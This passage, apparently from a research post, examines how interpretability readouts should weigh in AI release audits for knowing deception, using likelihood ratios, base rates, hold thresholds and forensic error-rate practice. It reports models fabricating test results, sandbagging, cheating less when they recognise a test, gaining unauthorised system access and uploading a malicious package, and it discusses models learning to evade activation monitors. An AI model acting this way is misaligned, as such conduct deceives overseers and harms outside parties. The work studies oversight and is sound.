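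Denamganaï defines the informativeness of a claim as −log *μ*, where *μ* is the share of activations for which the claim is true. "The model is processing text" is always true, so it scores zero. Bazzani and Mossing ran into the trade-off between truth and informativeness when they rewarded a verbalizer for verifiably true claims. Applying the reward throughout training made the readouts vague and heavily hedged, so they used it only in a short final phase.

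Even a readout with a high hit rate is weak evidence if it is also common when the claim it supports is false. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether readouts named the word each of several models had been trained on. "Book" appeared in 40% of readouts from Qwen2.5-7B models trained on other words, so even if it appeared in every readout from the "book" model, the ratio of the two rates would be only 2.5. Torrielli and colleagues used a suitable measure, dividing the rate of threat-related readouts during an attack by the rate outside it. The ratio was no higher than 1 in their access-code conversations.

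### Data that would supply a ratio

To calculate a ratio for knowing deception, auditors need two sets of transcripts in which models make the same kind of false statement. In one set the model knows the statement is false, and in the other the model believes it is true. The auditors then run the same verbalizer and flagging rule on both sets. Bazzani and Mossing's test with broken tools includes only cases of fabrication, so it could supply at most the ratio's numerator.

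The hard part is showing what the model believed. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is removed, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. Their dataset of 163,016 labelled transcripts relies mainly on the first kind, because those labels don't depend on which model is being tested. They built the dataset for probes, but auditors could run a verbalizer on the same transcripts.

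*Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed the models that researchers had trained to deceive and whose weights were public, and judged that none came with strong enough evidence of belief for its purposes. The creators of one set had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

Bad labels can make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose half of the "deceptive" models in the invented example had no internal representation of their deception, and the tool flagged them at the same rate as honest models. It must then have flagged 55% of the other half, which makes the true ratio 11 instead of 6. But researchers who train a model to deceive may also give it an unusually obvious representation of deception, which would make the tool look better than it would be in a real audit. Without better labels, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

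### The objection that base rates are guesswork

The 2% base rate is a guess, because nobody has a large sample of comparable frontier models with known intentions, so a sceptic can accept all of this arithmetic and still reject the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues observe that models rarely deceive spontaneously, but "rarely" could mean one in 50 or one in 5,000. People can also choose a base rate that gives the answer they want. With a ratio of 6, a developer who assumes 0.1% gets 0.6%, and a critic who assumes 20% gets 60%.

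One reply is to use a range and find out whether the disagreement matters. The calculation can run backwards, from a probability that would change someone's mind to the base rate needed to reach it:

$$\text{prior odds needed} = \frac{\text{target odds}}{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

With a likelihood ratio of 6, deception is more likely than not only if the base rate is above 14%. With two independent findings and a combined ratio of 48, a base rate just above 2% is enough. People who disagree about the base rate may still agree on whether it exceeds the threshold. If they don't, they at least know what they disagree about. This calculation doesn't settle how probable deception must be to justify delaying a release.

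The other reply is to report only the ratio. ENFSI tells examiners to give the probability of the findings under each account and leave the probability of the accounts to the court. In an audit, the auditor would report that the readout is about six times as likely from a deceptive model as from an honest one, and whoever makes the release decision would supply the base rate. On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, a ratio of 6 means the findings are only "slightly more probable" if the model is deceptive than if it is honest. Silence favours honesty by a ratio of 1.4, which falls in the lowest band, for observations that don't help to decide between the accounts.

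Reporting only the ratio keeps auditors from presenting a guess as a measurement, but it leaves someone else to guess the base rate. A jury hears other evidence about the accused, while executives deciding on a release may know no more about base rates than the auditors do. They could also easily misread "six times as likely" to mean that deception is six times as likely as honesty. The best report would probably give both the ratio and the resulting probability at several base rates.

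The ratio can be guesswork too, and forensic scientists disagree about what to do then. ENFSI lets examiners use personal probabilities if they can justify them. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects this and argues that practitioners should estimate the ratio from data and report its precision. The Regulator takes a middle course. Experts give a number when the data are good, an order of magnitude when the data are limited, and only words when they have nothing but experience to go on. Nobody may convert the words back into a number. A number would be hard to justify even in the invented example, because with 100 transcripts of each kind the interval of 2.4 to 14.8 overlaps three bands of the Regulator's scale.

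An auditor can't calculate a ratio for the Mythos 5.1 readout, because nobody has published how often a verbalizer writes "inventing a narrative" when a model knows its results are false and how often it does so when the model doesn't know. Under ENFSI's rule for such cases, an examiner who can't assign a ratio can't assess the strength of the finding. The auditor can still report the phrase as a lead, along with possible explanations for it, but should not describe it as strong or weak evidence that the model knew.

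## Deciding whether to hold, investigate or release

People deciding whether to release a model often can't wait for someone to measure a readout's likelihood ratio. Without that measurement, they can ignore the readout, investigate because of it, or count it as evidence for or against the model.

### How Anthropic has used readouts in release assessments

Anthropic lists ten patterns found when its AI investigator read Mythos 5.1 transcripts with an NLA and people reviewed the results. Each has a rating from one to five for how much the internal state revealed about the model's motives. In one pattern, the model seemed to think its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. In another, it behaved well, steering a dependent user towards friends and a therapist over many simulated months, while readouts described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example".

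Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, partly because earlier models had shown similar ones. The five-point scale measures how informative a state is, not how dangerous it is, and Anthropic's description doesn't specify a rating that would have delayed the launch. The activations also came from an early snapshot, whereas most of the card's other evaluations used the final model.

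In that card, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to readouts. The rating then stayed the same while one measure based on readouts rose. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that measure, which is the share of audit transcripts in which a judge decided that the readouts connected awareness of a test to something the model did.

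| Model | Month in 2026 | Test awareness linked to a choice | Overall misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | July | 32% | No new concerns beyond Fable 5, rated very low |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 35% | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 36% | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 43% | Low |

The ratings in the first and third rows come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating for Mythos 5.2.

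Leaving the rating alone may have been right, because the measure doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either. The measure also depends on the causal claim that awareness shaped a choice. In the CHIVE experiments, readouts almost never contained causal claims, so the judge may be adding much of the causal link itself.

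A simple behavioural experiment can estimate how much test awareness changes behaviour, without using readouts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment. Suppose a model recognises 43% of an audit's tasks as tests, and cheats on 7% of those and 34% of the rest. The audit would find cheating in 0.57 × 34% + 0.43 × 7%, or about 22% of tasks, and understate the rate in ordinary use by a third. Readouts that indicate test awareness may therefore be most useful as a reason to give good behaviour less weight.

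Anthropic has also used readouts to investigate real harm. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

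Most of the evidence for the revised account was behavioural. When Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about roughly 1% of them. Making the environment look more real did not significantly change what the model did, although an unambiguous statement that a server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic also used an NLA and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The results only weakly suggested that the model's statements might differ from its internal state.

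The readouts helped explain the incident, while the behaviour led Anthropic to add new pre-release tests. Anthropic's earlier audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, which is a reason to doubt the reassurance it drew from Mythos 5.1's similarity to earlier models.

In the Opus 4.6 audit, readouts led researchers to the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. The developer responded with a repair rather than a decision to delay or restrict the release. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that readouts showed the model thinking about avoiding detection when it cheated on a training task. Rathod (2026) describes unspoken test awareness in about 29% of that model's transcripts, which Anthropic considered low enough to keep its confidence in the assessment. Without a limit set in advance, nobody can tell whether 43% would have been too high. Mowshowitz makes the same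 complaint about biological risk, asking what higher number would have triggered the next threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking that severe misalignment across many contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One is the alignment assessment, and the report lists undetected test awareness as a limitation. If readouts support this argument, they do so mainly by not revealing a problem, which is weak evidence when the tool misses many problems.

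These examples all come from one developer. Public documents don't make clear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind lets readouts influence a release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how transparent and verifiable the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but it doesn't assess the models.

### Exclude readouts, follow them up or weigh them

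A developer could exclude readouts from release decisions until someone has validated them. The best argument for this is that people can't disregard the word "fabricated" once they have read it, and warnings and training only partly help. Exclusion also protects the tool, because if no decision depends on readouts, nobody has a reason to train a model until its readouts look innocent.

But the other evidence isn't fully validated either. Anthropic trusts models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions more than readouts, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Yet Anthropic found in testing that new monitors that read this reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what they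 write in their reasoning. And since there is no agreed way to establish what a model believed, the condition "until validated" might never be met.

Using readouts only as leads avoids this problem. The Russian replies are the best argument for this policy, because the readouts suggested a hypothesis and the training data confirmed it. If the hypothesis had been wrong, the developer would have lost some staff time. The policy's weakness is that if the launch date arrives before a lead is corroborated, the developer releases the model as if the readout had shown nothing concerning.

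The argument for weighing readouts as evidence is that release decisions already involve uncertain judgements, and ignoring relevant evidence makes them worse. In the invented example used earlier, one readout raised the probability of deception from 2% to 10.9%. An auditor who excludes the readout still acts on a probability, but a less accurate one. Anthropic weighs readouts informally when it treats agreement between an NLA and the template lens as "meaningful evidence" that an activation encoded a concept. Weighing is risky, though, because it requires a likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured the ratio for "inventing a narrative", so 6 and 1.2 would be equally easy to defend.

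The best policy therefore depends on the claim. Auditors should treat readouts as leads by default, and someone should have to follow up the serious ones before launch. Auditors should weigh a readout as evidence only if they have measured a ratio for that kind of claim with the same tool. They should exclude statements about why a model acted, unless an experiment supports them.

### How much suspicion justifies a hold

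Holding a release costs something whether or not the model is deceptive. Let *C* be the cost of the delay, *H* the harm that a deceptive model would do if released, *p* the probability that the model is deceptive, and *d* the chance that the investigation finds and fixes the problem. A hold is better than an ordinary release when

$$p\,d\,H > C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{d\,H}$$

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the delay and the investigation always succeeds, the threshold for a hold is 5%. At 10.9%, the expected harm is 2.2 times as bad as the delay, so a hold is worthwhile even though the model is probably honest. An auditor can recommend a hold without accusing the model of anything. It makes sense for a developer to wait for proof only if the delay would be about as bad as the harm.

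| Harm as a multiple of the delay cost | Threshold if the investigation always works | Threshold if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |

The last column shows why a developer should not hold a model without a plan to learn more about it. If the investigation works half the time, a 10.9% suspicion barely justifies the delay. If it works a third of the time, the threshold rises to 15%, so a 10.9% suspicion is too low, and the developer should put its effort into a better investigation or into restrictions.

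With a ratio of 6 and a threshold of 5%, one incriminating readout justifies a hold if the base rate is above 0.87%. So a developer and a critic should both want an investigation, even if the developer thinks 1% of such models deceive and the critic thinks 20% do.

Restricted release is another option. Suppose restrictions cause a quarter of the loss that a delay does and prevent 60% of the harm. With the harm still set at 20 times the loss from a delay, and an investigation that always works, ordinary release has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is below 2.1%, restricted release between 2.1% and 9.4%, and a hold above that. But the restrictions have to suit the problem. Limiting access to vetted users helps against misuse but does less against a deceptive model, which can deceive vetted users too. Requiring a person to approve the model's more consequential actions would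 probably help more against deception.

*H* should include only harm that the hold would prevent. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from use within the company. Delaying the public launch while staff keep giving the model important work may therefore prevent only a small part of the harm. *C* should include harm that continues during the delay. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task, so holding it would have left users with models that do this more often.

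The developer bears most of the losses from delay, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a release. A launch team that chooses its own numbers could easily set a threshold that no readout would ever reach, so someone outside the team should set the multiple before anyone opens the readouts.

The readout hardly affects the decision about the made-up game results. In the earlier example, it raised the probability that the model knowingly fabricated them only from 50% to 55%. Both figures are far above 5%, so the auditor should investigate with or without the readout if serious harm is at stake. But a badly tested game opponent does little harm. If that harm were half as great as the harm from a delay, even certainty that the model lied wouldn't justify a hold. The stronger reason to worry is that a model that lies about a game might also lie about something important, but nobody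 has measured how often the first kind of lie predicts the second.

### Why an uncorroborated readout should never clear a model

A sensible default is that an uncorroborated readout may start an investigation but may never clear a model. This asymmetry follows from the error rates of the tool in the example, not from a bias towards suspicion. An incriminating readout multiplies the odds of deception by 6, while one that mentions no deception multiplies them by 0.74. With a threshold of 5%, the first changes the decision if the earlier probability was between 0.87% and 5%, and the second only if it was between 5% and 6.7%.

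More transcripts don't help much. If the tool can't detect deception at all in half of deceptive models, even an unlimited number of silent transcripts could clear a model only if the prior probability that it was deceptive was below 9.5%. The rule therefore gives up very little useful evidence, and it removes an easy way for a company under pressure to reassure itself.

A readout's content can also be reassuring. Mythos Preview's readouts described the model's workaround for a safety classifier as legitimate, but a verbalizer can hallucinate an innocent motive as easily as a guilty one. The misreported tool result in Opus 4.6 is a harder case for the rule, because the innocent explanation in the readouts seems to have been largely correct. However, the auditors also had an attribution graph. Under the rule, the readouts could suggest the innocent explanation, but auditors would need other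 evidence to accept it.

The rule should apply only to interpretability tools whose silence is weak evidence. The lie-detecting probe described earlier was accurate enough on one pair of models that its silence could lower a suspicion of up to 46% to below the threshold. If auditors had shown that a tool was this accurate on models like the one under audit, they would waste good evidence by refusing to clear any suspicion based on its silence.

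A more serious objection is that the rule discourages developers from running the tool. If readouts can only delay a launch, a company that never collects any will launch sooner. The rule should therefore require developers to run the tool on a fixed sample of transcripts, chosen in advance, before every release. A developer that skips this step should have to use a higher base rate or restrict the release, so that it doesn't benefit from having found nothing.

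### Whether false alarms would make holds meaningless

The tool in the example would flag about 15 of 300 transcripts from an honest model, so holding a release after any flag would mean holding every release. Staff would soon, with good reason, treat holds as a formality. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated seven weeks after the Opus 5.5 system card, which came three weeks after the card for Mythos 5.1. At that pace, a routine two-week hold would take up much of the time between releases.

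Requiring a minimum number of flags partly solves the problem. If transcripts are independent, an honest model will produce 25 or more flags in 300 transcripts only about 0.9% of the time. The auditor should confirm this figure on real honest models. A count can still miss a model that deceives rarely but seriously, so one readout about hiding stolen credentials deserves attention even if the other 299 transcripts look innocent.

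In such a case, auditors can investigate without holding the release. Rereading a transcript and rerunning it with a changed prompt might take a day, and launch preparations can continue in the meantime. This check is far less disruptive than a delay, so a much weaker suspicion is enough to justify it. Auditors then hold the release only if the check supports the suspicion.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the tool flagged 6 deceptive models and 49 honest ones. Suppose an independent check then supports the suspicion for 80% of those deceptive models and 10% of those honest ones.

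| Stage | Deceptive models | Honest models | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a readout | 6 | 49 | 10.9% |
| Held after the check | 4.8 | 4.9 | 49.5% |
| Released after the check | 1.2 | 44.1 | 2.6% |

The independent check reduces the number of holds from 55 to about 10, about half of them on deceptive models. The flagged models it clears are now below the 5% threshold because of the check, not the readout. Another 14 deceptive models were never flagged, so following up on flags cannot catch them.

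Air traffic controllers continued to respond to real conflicts when almost half of their alerts were false, so people can tolerate many false alarms if each one is quick to check. It is less clear whether they could if nearly every alarm were false. Auditors should record how often investigations confirm a suspicion, but they shouldn't stop investigating too early. Even if 20 investigations in a row find nothing, one in seven flagged models could still be deceptive, assuming the investigations would have detected any deception.

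Before an investigation starts, the auditors should also write down which result would clear the model and which would extend the hold. Otherwise the investigation will tend to end when the launch date arrives, whatever they have found.

### When the readouts come from an earlier snapshot

Further training can remove a problem, create one, or change how the model represents it. Anthropic's finding about invented test results therefore describes the early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 and doesn't establish whether the released model does the same thing. The reassuring readouts from that snapshot can't be assumed to apply to the released model either.

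A finding about an early snapshot still matters for how staff use that snapshot, because a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during an evaluation. Anthropic has not yet investigated this incident as deeply as the others, partly because that version came from a significantly different mix of training environments. That is a fair reason to expect less insight into current models from investigating it.

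Auditors can run two tests on the final model to find out whether a problem survived. They can give it the original prompts and see whether it still invents results. If it invents none in 60 attempts, a rate of nearly 5% remains plausible. They can also run the old transcript, including the false statement, through the final model and take new readouts at the same tokens. Because the text is identical, any change in the readouts comes from the model or from the verbalizer's ability to read it. This test can't replace the first, since a model may react differently to a false statement it didn't write.

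After any substantial training of the target model, auditors should also retest the verbalizer on honest controls and on models with planted secrets. The secret-word experiment showed that a verbalizer can keep working after the target model changes, but Dingeto's probes stopped working after further training. Until auditors have retested the verbalizer, they should treat the old likelihood ratio as out of date and use new readouts only as leads.

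### Training a model against its readouts

A developer that finds incriminating readouts will want to make them go away. The most direct way is to penalise the model during training whenever a readout mentions deception, but this can destroy the tool's value without making the model honest. Let *π* be the share of transcripts in which the model deceives, *t* the share of those that the tool flags, and *f* the share of honest transcripts that it flags. The total share flagged is

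$$F = \pi\,t + (1-\pi)\,f$$

Suppose the model deceives in 10% of transcripts (*π*), and the tool flags 30% of those (*t*) and 5% of the honest ones. The tool then flags 7.5% of all transcripts (*F*). If training brings *F* down to 5%, the model may have stopped deceiving, so that *π* is zero. Or it may deceive as often as before, but with activations that no longer lead the verbalizer to write about deception, so that *t* has fallen to 5%. The penalty falls by the same amount in both cases, and the readouts afterwards look the same.

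Developers can also do this without intending to. Suppose a company trains ten snapshots that all deceive at the original rate, reads 100 transcripts from each, and releases the one with the fewest flags. Each snapshot would average 7.5 flags, but the lowest count among the ten would typically be only three or four by luck. Because the company selected for a low count, it should not cite that count as evidence of honesty. It should test the chosen snapshot on new transcripts.

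This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes it among the risks to consider when monitoring training. The risk grows as interpretability tools move closer to training. Anthropic used activations to monitor transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. Such monitoring is useful and does no harm by itself, but harm starts when engineers keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging problems.

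Developers can avoid this and still act on what readouts reveal. When the Opus 4.6 researchers traced the Russian replies to faulty translations, the developer could correct the data and check whether the model now answered in English. Neither step rewards the model for having different readouts. A developer can repair a suspected cause of deception in the same way, and judge the repair by the model's behaviour on tests that weren't used to choose it. Anthropic did something similar for biased reasoning and found that additional alignment training reduced it on a held-out evaluation.

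A developer can also reserve one interpretability tool for the final audit, keeping it out of training and model selection. This offers some protection, but a model that has learned to hide a concept from one tool may also hide it from others that read the same activations. Auditors can test for this by planting a known deception in a copy of the final model and checking whether the reserved tool finds it. If the tool misses it there but found the same deception in a copy of an earlier snapshot, a drop in incriminating readouts between the two versions is not evidence that the model became more honest.

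## Disclosing error rates to those who decide

The people who approve a release rarely have time to read transcripts or readouts, so they read an audit report. A sentence in it such as "internal evidence suggests that the model knew" can leave out all the doubts the auditor had while writing it. Stating how often the tool is wrong helps only if it changes how readers use the finding.

### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

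Disclosure changed pilots' behaviour in a flight simulator. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw continually updated information about its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Those with updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and more often reversed their first response when that response wasn't working.

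Both groups knew that the aid made mistakes, but only one knew when to expect them. An audit report can give its readers similar knowledge by stating the error rate for the kind of claim in question rather than for the whole tool. Printing the tool's own confidence beside each finding would be misleading if that confidence is uninformative, as it was when activation oracles rated their own answers.

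Explaining why a tool makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. In three experiments reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

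If an auditor explains that verbalizers garble names but usually get the theme right, readers might forgive the garbled names and also accept a claim about what the model knew, even though the explanation doesn't cover such claims. Auditors who explain a tool's mistakes should therefore also give a measured error rate or say that nobody has measured one.

Jurors, like executives, have to act on expert evidence that they can't check. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 mock jurors a written robbery case in which a fingerprint or a voice comparison was the only link to the defendant. Telling the jurors about error rates reduced guilty votes when the evidence was a fingerprint, but not when it was a voice comparison, which they already doubted. Guilty votes also did not fall when the fingerprint examiner gave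 a likelihood ratio instead of declaring a match.

Disclosing error rates may therefore most lower the trust of executives who take readouts at face value, and have little effect on those who already dismiss them.

Cautious wording is a poor substitute for an error rate. In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett and Scurich (2020) found that toning down an examiner's conclusion did not reduce guilty verdicts unless the examiner said only that he "cannot exclude the defendant's gun". Cross-examination didn't change this. Stetson University (2025) quotes an Illinois court opinion on what may be the same research, in which jurors convicted as often after hearing "consistent with" as after hearing a full identification. An auditor who writes that readouts are "consistent with deception" should expect many readers to read this as a finding of deception.

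A second expert may do better. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, tested a defence expert's rebuttals on 1,716 adults and concluded that such rebuttals can neutralise fingerprint evidence. In one version, the expert only explained the general risk of error. A developer could ask someone outside the audit team to argue against the audit's most serious finding.

Mock jurors have nothing to gain from either verdict, but executives may want to release the model. A false-alarm rate alone would give executives a reason to doubt only the readouts that indicate a problem, so an audit report should always include the rate of missed problems alongside it.

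### Why one accuracy figure misleads

*Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) reproduces the results of an earlier test of fingerprint examiners.

| | Examiner answered "match" | Examiner answered "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Prints from the same source | 409 | 35 |
| Prints from different sources | 3 | 441 |

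Examiners were right about 850 of 888 pairs, or 95.7%. This overall figure does not show that they missed about 8% of the true matches but wrongly declared a match for only 0.7% of the other pairs. A detective who has just ruled someone out needs to know how often examiners miss true matches, while an innocent suspect needs to know how often they declare false ones.

Overall accuracy also depends on how many of the pairs really match. If only one pair in ten matched, the same examiners would be 98.6% accurate without having improved. A single figure for readouts would hide differences in accuracy between themes, names and claims about cognition.

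Expressing a rate as counts makes it clearer what the rate describes. "The tool is 24% accurate" could mean that 24% of readouts are entirely right, or that any given claim has a 24% chance of being true. "Of 100 claims about details, the text supported 24" is less ambiguous because it specifies what the auditors counted and how many there were. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people understood counts like these more easily than probabilities.

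Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment comparing counts with likelihood ratios. They told 738 people about a fingerprint at a murder scene and asked how likely it was to be the defendant's. Some participants read that the evidence was a certain number of times more likely if the print was his, with ratios from 5 into the hundreds of thousands or more. Others read how many times examiners had been right in 100 comparisons of each kind, from 50 to 99. As the evidence grew stronger, ratings rose 3.7 times as steeply with counts as with ratios. The researchers concluded that people are more sensitive to the strength of evidence when they see counts.

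That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two scales covered different ranges. For someone who starts from even odds, a ratio of 5 gives 83% and a ratio of 55 gives 98%, so the ratings have little room to rise. If people calculated correctly, their ratings would rise about 3.5 times as steeply with counts as with ratios, which is almost exactly what happened.

The average ratings are better evidence in favor of counts. If participants started from even odds, the correct average would be 75% with counts and 96% with ratios. Their actual averages were 74% and 77%. Some of those who saw ratios may have sensibly allowed for human error, which a ratio of several thousand leaves out, but the ratio group's average was still much further from the calculated answer.

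In a second experiment, people who saw only a ratio of 5.5 million gave the print, on average, an 84% chance of being the defendant's. The average fell to 66% when people also read that examiners were right 63 times in 100, close to the 63% given by people who saw only the counts. This was sensible, because such a high rate of examiner error makes the ratio almost irrelevant. The result also suggests that readers of an audit report containing both will mostly follow the counts.

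Counts can also mislead if problems are more common in the test than in actual use. In the invented example used earlier, a tool flagged 30 of 100 deceptive transcripts and 5 of 100 honest ones. An auditor could truthfully report that 30 of the 35 flagged transcripts, or 86%, were deceptive. But if 2% of transcripts in actual use were deceptive, only 10.9% of flagged transcripts would be. The auditor should therefore report the results for deceptive and honest transcripts separately.

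### What happened when courts asked for error rates

American courts have had a similar problem with fingerprint and bullet evidence, where some examiners testified that their error rate was zero or negligible. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that nobody can establish the validity of a subjective method without measuring how often examiners get the right answer.

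PCAST wanted tests in which many examiners judged samples as poor as those in real cases. It said that nobody dealing with the examiners should know the answers, and that researchers should decide in advance how to analyze the results. It wanted courts to hear the upper end of the confidence interval for the false-positive rate. The upper end was 1 in 306 in one fingerprint study and 1 in 18 in another. It was 1 in 46 in the only firearms study that PCAST considered well designed.

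In some firearms studies, the right gun was always among the options, so examiners could find it by elimination. PCAST's 2017 addendum reported that these designs had understated false positives and inconclusive answers more than 100-fold. Tests such as AuditBench share part of this flaw, because every model in them has something to find.

Practitioners objected strongly. On the day PCAST published its report, the Justice Department complained that PCAST had overlooked studies that seemed to meet its criteria. PCAST asked for them and considered more than 400 papers suggested by 26 respondents, but the department eventually replied that it had none to add. Many forensic organisations argued that they could establish validity without such tests, through examiners' experience, training and professional standards. Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, objected that PCAST was trying to set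 its own thresholds for what courts could admit.

In January 2021 the Justice Department rejected PCAST's central demands, arguing that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners or cases. Temple Law School's *“Trumpian” Forensics* (2021) accuses the department of quoting selectively from earlier reports on error rates.

The department was right that no single rate fits every case, which is a reason to publish several rates rather than none. In *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), the Bullet Black Box Working Group, made up largely of firearms examiners, also warned against quoting one overall rate. The study it reviewed covered 3,156 comparisons by 49 examiners. Results varied with the gun, the ammunition and the damage to the bullet, and a few examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors. The group recommended that anyone quoting a rate from the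 study state these conditions and how they calculated the rate.

An examiner's error rate depends on how "inconclusive" answers are counted. PCAST gave the extreme example of 1,000 tests with 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false matches and no correct answers. The false-positive rate is 1% of all tests but 100% of the conclusive ones. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) showed that leaving out inconclusive answers raised the rate in a real handwriting study from 3.1% to 3.6%. Vague readouts cause the same problem. If auditors count "weighing its approach" as a correct claim, they make the tool look more accurate than it is.

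People can also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how Houston's crime laboratory began mixing mock cases with routine work in December 2015 so that examiners would not know which cases were tests. Some examiners recognised them anyway. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports a later analysis in which examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had spotted a test.

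Few examiners took part, critics dispute the analysis, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation. The concern is still reasonable for audits, because if auditors know which readouts are planted, their error rate on those readouts may not apply to their ordinary work.

*Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a "sea change" in how judges review firearms evidence, but Undark notes that some courts have barred firearms testimony while others still admit it. By then, examiners had compared bullets for about a century, and courts had many precedents for accepting their conclusions. Developers have used readouts in release assessments for only about a year, so they can still measure the error rates before people get used to relying on readouts whose error rates are unknown.

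### What an audit report should state

An audit report should identify the tool and the exact version of the model, because error rates can differ between training runs. Even careful developers can confuse models. A day after publishing its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation because it had come from Opus 4.6.

The auditor should then give the error rate for that kind of claim and its source. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey of 183 forensic examiners in which 79% could not cite a source for their error rate estimates. If nobody has measured the rate, the entry should read "not measured", because readers may take a blank to mean no problem exists.

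The auditor should include separate entries for false alarms on control transcripts and for how the transcripts and excerpts were chosen, because the most striking of 300 readouts is much weaker evidence than one picked at random. The auditor should also list every attempt at corroboration, including those that failed, and state how many findings the report leaves out and why.

The table fills in these entries for an invented finding, that a model knew it was reporting tests it had not run.

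| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Tool and model version | An NLA trained on release candidate 2 and used on candidate 3, which is the version proposed for release. The auditors measured the rates below on candidate 3. |
| Error rate for this kind of claim | In 80 conversations, the model reported results after reading that no test had run. The tool flagged 32 and missed 48. In 80 others, a convincing fake result gave the model reason to believe that the test had run. The tool flagged 12. |
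| False alarms on controls | The tool flagged 3 of 150 ordinary coding transcripts in which the tests did run. The true rate could be as high as 5 in 100. |
| Choice of transcripts and excerpts | The auditors drew 300 coding transcripts at random and found invented test results in 11 by checking the logs. The tool flagged 5 of the 11. The excerpt in the report is the clearest of the five. |
| Corroboration tried | When the auditors added a convincing fake result to the 11 conversations, flags fell from 5 to 2. A probe flagged 3 of the original 5 and 2 of the other 6. An intervention based on an edited readout failed: the model invented results in 8 of 20 runs with it and 9 of 20 without it. |
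| Findings left out | The audit produced 14 findings, and the report discusses 4. Three of the others also concerned deception but did not recur in a second sample. The remaining seven were minor. |

These counts let readers calculate the strength of the evidence. The tool flags knowing cases 2.7 times as often as unknowing ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 4.8. If a reader initially put the probability that the model knew in a particular conversation at 50%, a flag would raise it to 73%, or to between 60% and 83% given the uncertainty in the ratio.

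With these rates, we would expect four to five flags in the 11 conversations if the model always knew, and about two if it never did. The total of five therefore fits better with the model knowing, although flags from one model may share a cause. Because the intervention failed, we still don't know whether that knowledge was connected to the false reports.

The auditor could summarise this in two sentences: "The model invented test results in 11 of 300 coding tasks. Readouts give limited support to the claim that it knew, and we found no evidence that this knowledge caused the false reports." These sentences and the table fit on one page, so an executive could read them before a meeting.

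### What developers publish now and what the law requires

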